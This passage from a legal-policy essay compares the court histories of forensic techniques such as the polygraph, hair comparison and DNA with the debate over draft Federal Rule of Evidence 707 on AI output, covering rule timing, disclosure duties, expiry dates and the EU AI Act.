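DNA disputes ended quickly partly because researchers could create samples knowing whose DNA was in them. Polygraph researchers must stage crimes to create cases in which they know who is lying, and the subjects then have little to lose.

This explanation accounts for the polygraph's long stalemate better than any other, but it doesn't account for hair comparison. Anyone could have collected hairs from 200 people and asked examiners to match them without knowing the answers. Researchers could also have asked bullet manufacturers for data. But the people offering the evidence were already getting it admitted without such research. A prosecutor whose expert is admitted every time has no reason to pay for a study that might discredit the expert's method, and a single defendant can't afford one.

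When laboratories later retested old hairs using DNA, the results happened to provide known answers for checking the earlier work. This check works only for crimes that leave biological evidence. Bohan argued in 2004 that courts would already have reviewed arson investigators' methods if DNA could prove wrongful arson convictions as clearly as it proves wrongful rape convictions. The order in which techniques fell from favor may therefore reflect which mistakes DNA could expose rather than which techniques were least reliable.

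### Precedent and the fear of replacing the jury

Precedent explains why early rulings lasted. It helped keep voiceprints and bitemarks admissible and polygraphs inadmissible. But it can't explain the first ruling on any technique, and courts quickly departed from it on DNA once geneticists objected. They seem to have followed precedent mostly when nobody gave them a strong reason not to.

Some judges feared that a lie detector would take over the jury's job, but this was probably not the main reason courts excluded polygraphs. The fear would explain why courts were especially hostile to polygraphs, since a fingerprint or DNA match leaves jurors to decide which witnesses are honest. However, Arizona and many other states admit a polygraph when both sides agree beforehand, and an agreement doesn't protect the jury's role. Judges also let jurors hear enormous odds against a chance DNA match,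 which could overwhelm them at least as easily as an examiner's opinion.

No single cause explains all six histories, and the most convincing account combines three. Courts admitted a technique early when the prosecution offered it and the defense had no independent scientist. They then kept admitting it because of precedent. The technique was seriously challenged only when an outsider had both a reason to test it and some way of knowing the right answer. The polygraph is the exception, since it had a powerful opponent from the start and there have never been enough cases with reliably known answers to test it against.

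### Errors of timing and errors of substance

A court can rule at the wrong time and still reach the right result. In early DNA cases, judges admitted statistical calculations without good population data, but later research mostly vindicated the calculations. California judges rejected the same calculations in 1992, which was reasonable while scientists were divided but excluded a sound method. With voiceprints, hair comparison and bullet lead analysis, judges got both the timing and the substance wrong.

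Courts reached a defensible result on the polygraph, but partly for poor reasons. Much of Judge McCoy's reasoning in *Frye* would have applied to a perfect lie detector. A court's reason for excluding a test determines what could change the result. If a judge excludes a test because nobody knows its error rate, researchers know what they have to find out, but no study can answer the objection that only jurors may judge honesty.

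The two kinds of error also need different remedies. When a sound technique was admitted too early, laboratories could often fix the problem by working more carefully and retesting the samples, but if the technique itself was unsound, every old conviction that relied on it needed review. Even a sound technique could lead to a wrongful conviction, for example if a laboratory in 1988 mixed up two tubes of blood.

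### The trouble with six famous cases

Six techniques are too few to test seven or so explanations, and some of the explanations can't be told apart at all. For example, the polygraph is the only one of the six that defendants usually offered and the only one that claims to detect lies, so the record would look much the same whether judges were biased against defendants or merely protective of the jury.

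The six cases also influenced each other, so they provide less evidence than six separate cases would. The FBI used or promoted most of the techniques, and the National Academy of Sciences, or the council it runs, conducted five of the six national reviews. Judges also compared one technique with another.

The sample is also skewed toward famous techniques, because people write histories of the ones that caused a dispute or a scandal. These histories tend to leave out methods that courts admitted early and that worked well, which makes judges look worse than they are. They also tend to leave out bad methods that nobody has yet challenged, which makes judges look better than they are. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

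The statistical studies avoid some of this by counting hundreds of rulings, but they have their own selection problem. Cheng and Yoon point out that most state trial rulings are unpublished and that very few civil cases reach trial. One study found that 2.9 percent of injury cases did in 1991 and 1992. A better study would start with the techniques instead of the disputes. Researchers could list every new method that crime laboratories adopted in a given decade, then search trial transcripts to see what happened to each one, including those nobody objected to.

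## When to write rules for AI capabilities that keep improving

Several people who commented on draft Rule 707 cited history in arguing about its timing, but some of that history supports the other side.

### What the commenters took from the past

Polenberg (2026), a Florida trial lawyer, made the most direct appeal to the polygraph's history in *Public Comment on Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*. He argued that courts had managed the polygraph under existing doctrine and had never created "a separate evidentiary regime" for it, so AI didn't need one either. But the military and California both have rules that specifically restrict polygraph evidence, and New Mexico has a detailed procedure for admitting it. The Supreme Court case he cites, *Scheffer*, upheld the military's rule.

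Polenberg is right that the Federal Rules of Evidence have never mentioned the polygraph, and that ordinary federal courts reached defensible results without a rule on it. They did so by requiring the proponent to show that the test was generally accepted or reliable before the jury heard about it. He opposes that requirement for AI output and would leave reliability mostly to cross-examination. If judges treated AI output as they treated the polygraph, they would exclude most of it until someone had validated it.

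His warning about cost has better support. He predicts that parties will hire rival experts to argue about a system's training and update history even when its output concerns a minor point. The *Castro* hearing on DNA lasted twelve weeks, and the dispute over two versions of STRmix in *Caneiro* took three years. But both happened without a special rule, so not adopting Rule 707 would not prevent such hearings.

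The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers asked for a pause. Its *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that technology moves faster than law and that a rule adopted now could preserve outdated concepts for years. The Advisory Committee dislikes amending the same rule repeatedly, and states copy the federal text. Five states had already matched their rules to the 2023 version of Rule 702.

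Rules do last a long time. Military Rule 707 has barred polygraphs since 1991, and it doesn't require anyone to reconsider if lie detection improves. But court precedents also last. While rulemakers did nothing about hair comparison, prosecutors kept offering it and courts kept citing each other's decisions. A pause in rulemaking doesn't stop anyone from using the technology. NACDL itself says police already use facial recognition and genetic genealogy (tracing a suspect through relatives' DNA), sometimes without telling the defense.

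The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association thought it was time for a rule. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' summary of comments, the ACLU said that police officers often testify about a tool they were trained to use but don't understand. Voiceprints and hair comparison also spread before most defendants had an expert who could challenge them. The City Bar would limit the rule to machines that draw inferences and leave out those that only measure. Bullet-lead analysis supports that distinction, because the FBI measured the lead accurately and then drew an inference it couldn't justify.

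These examples show that someone should have acted sooner, but not which rule would have fixed the problem. A new federal rule might not have worked, since most courts went on admitting hair and bitemark evidence even after Rule 702 was amended in 2000 to expressly require reliable methods.

### How much AI changes while a rule is pending

A rule takes a long time to take effect, even after the committee finishes drafting it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) records that on May 2, 2025, the committee recommended final approval of a change to how Rule 801 treats witnesses' earlier inconsistent statements. Furman reported a year later that the Supreme Court had approved the change and sent it to Congress, with an effective date of December 1, 2026, which is 19 months after the committee finished its work.

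The first version of Rule 707 went out for comment in August 2025 and could have taken effect in December 2027 at the earliest. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks, gives an idea of how much AI might change in that time. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024.

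| Period | Length | Rise in best score at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Final committee approval to effect (Rule 801 change) | 19 months | 22 points |
| Publication to earliest effect (first version of Rule 707) | 27 months | 32 points |
| May 2026 redraft of Rule 707 to December 2029, if published in summer 2027 | 43 months | 50 points |

For comparison, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record that month, scoring 5 points more than the previous best model. The table assumes that the trend continues, which is not guaranteed, and the November record was already above that trend.

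A higher score on the index doesn't mean that a tool is more reliable for a particular purpose. Take the phone-analysis tool from the discussion of Rule 707, which named 70 percent of a dealer's real accomplices and 2 percent of everyone else in his contacts. Suppose a new version names 90 percent of accomplices but also 4 percent of everyone else. Among 300 contacts that include 4 accomplices, the results would be:

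| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplices named, on average | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Innocent people named, on average | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| Chance that a named person is an accomplice | 32% | 23% |

The new version is more useful to a detective who doesn't want to miss anyone, but it is weaker evidence against any one person on the list. An update could also lower both error rates, and a judge who relied on the old study would then undervalue the tool. And a police department may still be running a version from three years ago, even if better models exist.

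Rapid progress therefore makes some rules outdated much faster than others. A ban based on the error rates of 2025 systems could be wrong by the time it took effect. The four requirements in draft Rule 707 don't set a required level of performance, so a judge could apply them to a system from 2029 as easily as to one from 2025.

Definitions are more vulnerable, though some last well. Rule 707's definition of AI comes from a statute that Congress passed almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and it still covers today's systems because it describes what they do. Furman notes that the definition of generative AI in draft Rule 901(c) comes from an October 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, more than a year before the committee discussed the draft in May 2026. The wording still makes sense, but the official definition it was meant to match is no longer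 in force.

### Waiting for cases

The Federal Magistrate Judges Association advised the committee to see what problems arise before writing a rule. Bloomberg Law suggested that the delay to Rule 707 might show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

*Castro* is the best precedent for waiting to write rules. Probably nobody drafting a DNA rule in 1987 would have guessed that a laboratory would declare matches by eye and then search its database by a different standard. Defense lawyers discovered this because they had a real test to examine.

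Waiting fails when courts hear little evidence against a method. In most early voiceprint cases the defense called no expert, so rulemakers could learn little from the rulings about what was wrong with the method. Hair comparison went almost unchallenged for decades, so rulemakers who were waiting for disputes would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The first disputed cases may also be unrepresentative. The Justice Department warned the committee that lawyers would have a reason to act strategically because one ruling on an AI tool could affect many later cases. The department was objecting to Rule 707, but its objection applies at least as well to waiting. A prosecutor who wants a favorable precedent can choose a case with strong facts and an opponent who can't afford an expert.

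### A general standard, or a rule for one technology

Under a general standard, judges ask the same questions about every technique, and rulemakers don't have to predict what engineers will build. Rule 702 gave judges good grounds to exclude a voiceprint in *Angleton* and a brain scan in *Semrau*, although nobody had written a rule for either technique.

It can deal with AI in the same way when an expert testifies. A Law360 article quoted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), in which a federal judge in Delaware excluded a damages expert's use of two tools that scored the importance of patents. The expert couldn't explain how one tool calculated its scores. He understood the other, which its maker advertised as AI-powered, but had weighted all its factors equally without a reason.

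Judges can fail to apply a general standard. Bullet-lead testimony continued for more than a decade after *Daubert*, and it ended because the FBI stopped the tests. Rule 702 also doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, which is why Rule 707 was drafted.

A rule for a named technology can be more precise than a general standard. A judge applying Rule 702 might not think to ask for a list of earlier polygraphs, which New Mexico's rule requires. But a rule for a named technology can also go wrong, as Military Rule 707 does by excluding polygraph evidence no matter how well the test is validated.

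A rule that names a device also risks becoming obsolete. Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) notes that some local court rules made special provision for fax machines, which later technology made "vestigial at best". The foundation still preferred a rule explicitly about predictive AI to one about "machines", since nobody knows what future machines will do. Whether an instrument seems simple depends on what it is compared with, and the foundation also asked whether today's AI might one day count as a "simple scientific instrument", the category that the first draft exempted.

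Congress used a better method in the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which defines lie detectors partly by their use. The Act names the polygraph and a few other devices, then adds any similar device whose results someone uses to give an opinion on a person's honesty. It would probably cover an employer who screened applicants with an AI lie detector, although nobody in 1988 had one in mind. A definition based on use is harder to evade, and Congress can write one without knowing how the next device will work.

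### Notice, access and testing

Rulemakers can also require parties to disclose and test AI evidence without deciding how good AI is. Sheindlin's advice in *Castro* about which laboratory records to hand over would have been just as useful for the DNA method that soon replaced the one used in that case.

NACDL thinks a rule on AI evidence would probably be ineffective without such duties. It gives the example of facial recognition, in which someone chooses a photograph, edits it, selects a database, runs an algorithm and reviews the results. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong name. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court held that the program's design, its operation and the database it searched were relevant to reliability, and that the defendant should have this information.

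According to a summary by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Robert Thies, a lawyer who supported Rule 707, proposed a list of what the party offering AI output should disclose. The list includes the system's version, the data entered, any settings that affected the result and the name of the person who ran the system. It would fill a gap in the May 2026 draft note, which doesn't mention versions. It would also have prevented the problem in *Weber*, where the expert couldn't remember what he had typed into Copilot.

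But disclosure doesn't help if the important information doesn't exist. Even if the FBI had given the defense every measurement it made of a bullet, the defense wouldn't have known how many other people owned bullets from the same batch of lead. Only a duty to test, or a rule excluding untested evidence, gives anyone a reason to find out. Testing can be faster than rulemaking. PCAST expected that preparing test mixtures for DNA software would take only weeks.

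Access rules would do more if courts also paid for an expert to read what the other side discloses. Public defenders often can't afford one, and neither could most defendants in the voiceprint cases.

### Drafts in reserve and expiry dates

The committee is holding back its deepfake rule until courts need it. A draft can still be useful without being adopted. In a smaller project, the committee wrote safeguards for judges who let jurors question witnesses, but some members of the Standing Committee feared that a rule would encourage the practice. According to Furman, Capra suggested sending the draft to the Federal Judicial Center, which included guidance based on it in its handbook for trial judges.

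Canada has done something similar for deepfakes by publishing guidance for judges. Lee writes that the guidance discusses *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that police had altered body-camera footage. A handbook can include a case like that within months. But it can't raise the standard of proof, which is the main point of draft Rule 901(c).

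A draft can also sit unused long after people agree on it. Senior FBI representatives accepted a position on hair testimony in 1985, but the FBI took 27 years to put it into written standards. Nobody had set a date or an event that would force the FBI to act, and the committee hasn't set one for deepfakes either.

An expiry date would force officials to decide whether a rule should continue. If Military Rule 707 had been set to expire after fifteen years, they would have had to justify renewing it in 2006, when the National Research Council's review of polygraphs was available. They might well have renewed it, but they would have had to consider whether a recorded test about a specific event deserved different treatment from mass screening.

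The slow federal process makes short expiry dates impractical. Suppose Rule 707 took effect in December 2029 and expired five years later. To have a replacement ready, the committee would have to publish one by August 2032, after less than three years with the original. If the replacement was late, the old gap would reopen. A scheduled review that leaves the rule in force would avoid this, though a review would be easier to ignore than an expiry date.

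Provisional rules can also lead courts to exclude evidence that the rules' writers wanted admitted. The National Research Council's cautious method for calculating DNA odds ended when better data arrived, as a temporary rule should, but before then it led some courts to exclude matches that the council had wanted them to admit. Anyone who writes a temporary AI rule should state plainly what judges are to do while it lasts.

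### Asking scientists first

The strongest example in favor of commissioning a scientific review is bullet-lead testing, which the FBI gave up a year after the National Research Council's report. But some courts kept admitting voiceprints for two decades after an unfavorable review, and this is the strongest argument against relying on such a review. The FBI controlled bullet-lead testing, but nobody has that kind of control over AI evidence, because many companies sell AI tools to many police departments. An unfavorable review of AI evidence would therefore probably have effects more like those of the voiceprint report.

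Reviews are also slow. NIST took three and a half years to finalize its draft report on DNA mixtures. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, the best AI models would gain about 49 points in that time. A review of particular AI products would be out of date by the time it was published, but one that explained how to test a tool for courtroom use could remain valid through many releases.

The Federal Judicial Center's new *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* takes this approach in its chapter on AI. According to James Beck, a lawyer who commented on Rule 707, the manual advises judges to ask how often a system produces false positives or invents things, and whether anyone keeps its accuracy figures up to date.

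### The same problem in AI regulation

People who regulate AI outside the courts face a similar choice. David Collingridge gave the classic account of it, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

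Hair comparison fits the description. In the mid-1970s, when examiners were starting to use it widely, courts could have exposed its weaknesses with a few rulings requiring blind tests. Forty years later, correcting the damage meant searching for thousands of old reports and transcripts. Collingridge recommended choosing policies that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Excluding a technique until someone has tested it is usually easy to correct, because a court can admit the technique in the next case.

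Bengio and colleagues (2025) described an "evidence dilemma" in the first *International AI Safety Report*, which experts nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN helped to prepare. AI capabilities can advance quickly, before there is much evidence about their risks. Governments that act early may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, while those that wait may be unprepared for a serious risk. The second report, published in February 2026, raised the same problem.

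Two papers from 2025 proposed ways to handle this timing problem. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding too much proof before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules, including independent risk assessments and incident reports.

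Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, put more emphasis on making policy follow the evidence, but they also want governments to help produce it. They favor testing before release, more openness from developers, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers. The two papers therefore agree on most of the first steps and differ mainly over how dangerous it is to ask for proof.

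The forensic record supports what the papers agree on. Waiting for evidence is reasonable only if someone has a duty or a motive to collect it, and the laboratories that could have tested hair comparison had neither. The record is less helpful where the papers disagree. Hair comparison shows that assuming a method is safe can do harm, while the dispute over DNA statistics shows that a precaution against an uncertain risk can exclude sound evidence.

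The European Union's AI Act ties legal duties to capability. Since August 2025 it has placed extra duties on companies that develop general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering. Any model with "high-impact capabilities" falls into this category, and the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

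Since capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the European Commission can adjust the threshold without new legislation. This flexibility is an advantage over the Federal Rules of Evidence, where changing one number would take as long as adopting a rule.

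The computation threshold is only a rough measure of what regulators want to know. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build an equally capable model with less computation. The threshold also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong in a particular use. A facial recognition program far below it could contribute to the conviction of an innocent person, so a law based on general capability can't replace a court's examination of the specific tool used in a case.

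### Where courts are a poor guide

A judge rules on one use of a technique at a time, and the opposing party has a strong reason to look for faults. A regulator who sets conditions for a general-purpose model must consider uses nobody has tried yet. The people a model might harm often don't know they are at risk, and nobody represents them when the developer decides to release it. AI regulators may therefore hear even less from opponents than judges did in the voiceprint cases.

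Courts can also reverse an exclusion fairly easily. If a judge excludes a DNA result because the laboratory hasn't validated its software, the laboratory can validate it and prosecutors can offer later results. The individual defendant may still suffer. If Marston's test was right about James Frye, excluding it helped send an innocent man to prison for many years. But the legal system as a whole loses little by waiting for a validation study.

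Restricting a general-purpose AI model can do much more harm than excluding a type of evidence, since it may delay medical research, software and many other uses at once. A regulator therefore can't assume, as a judge often can, that saying no is the cautious choice.

Some harms from AI also can't be undone by a later decision. Wrongly admitted evidence can do irreversible harm to one person, and states had executed nine of the defendants in the FBI's hair review. Outside court, AI could do far more damage. Once a developer publishes a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, nobody can recall every copy. That is an argument for acting on weaker evidence than a court would require, but the history of forensic evidence can't show how much weaker. None of the six techniques could have caused a catastrophe, so judges never had to decide how much proof to require before preventing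 one.
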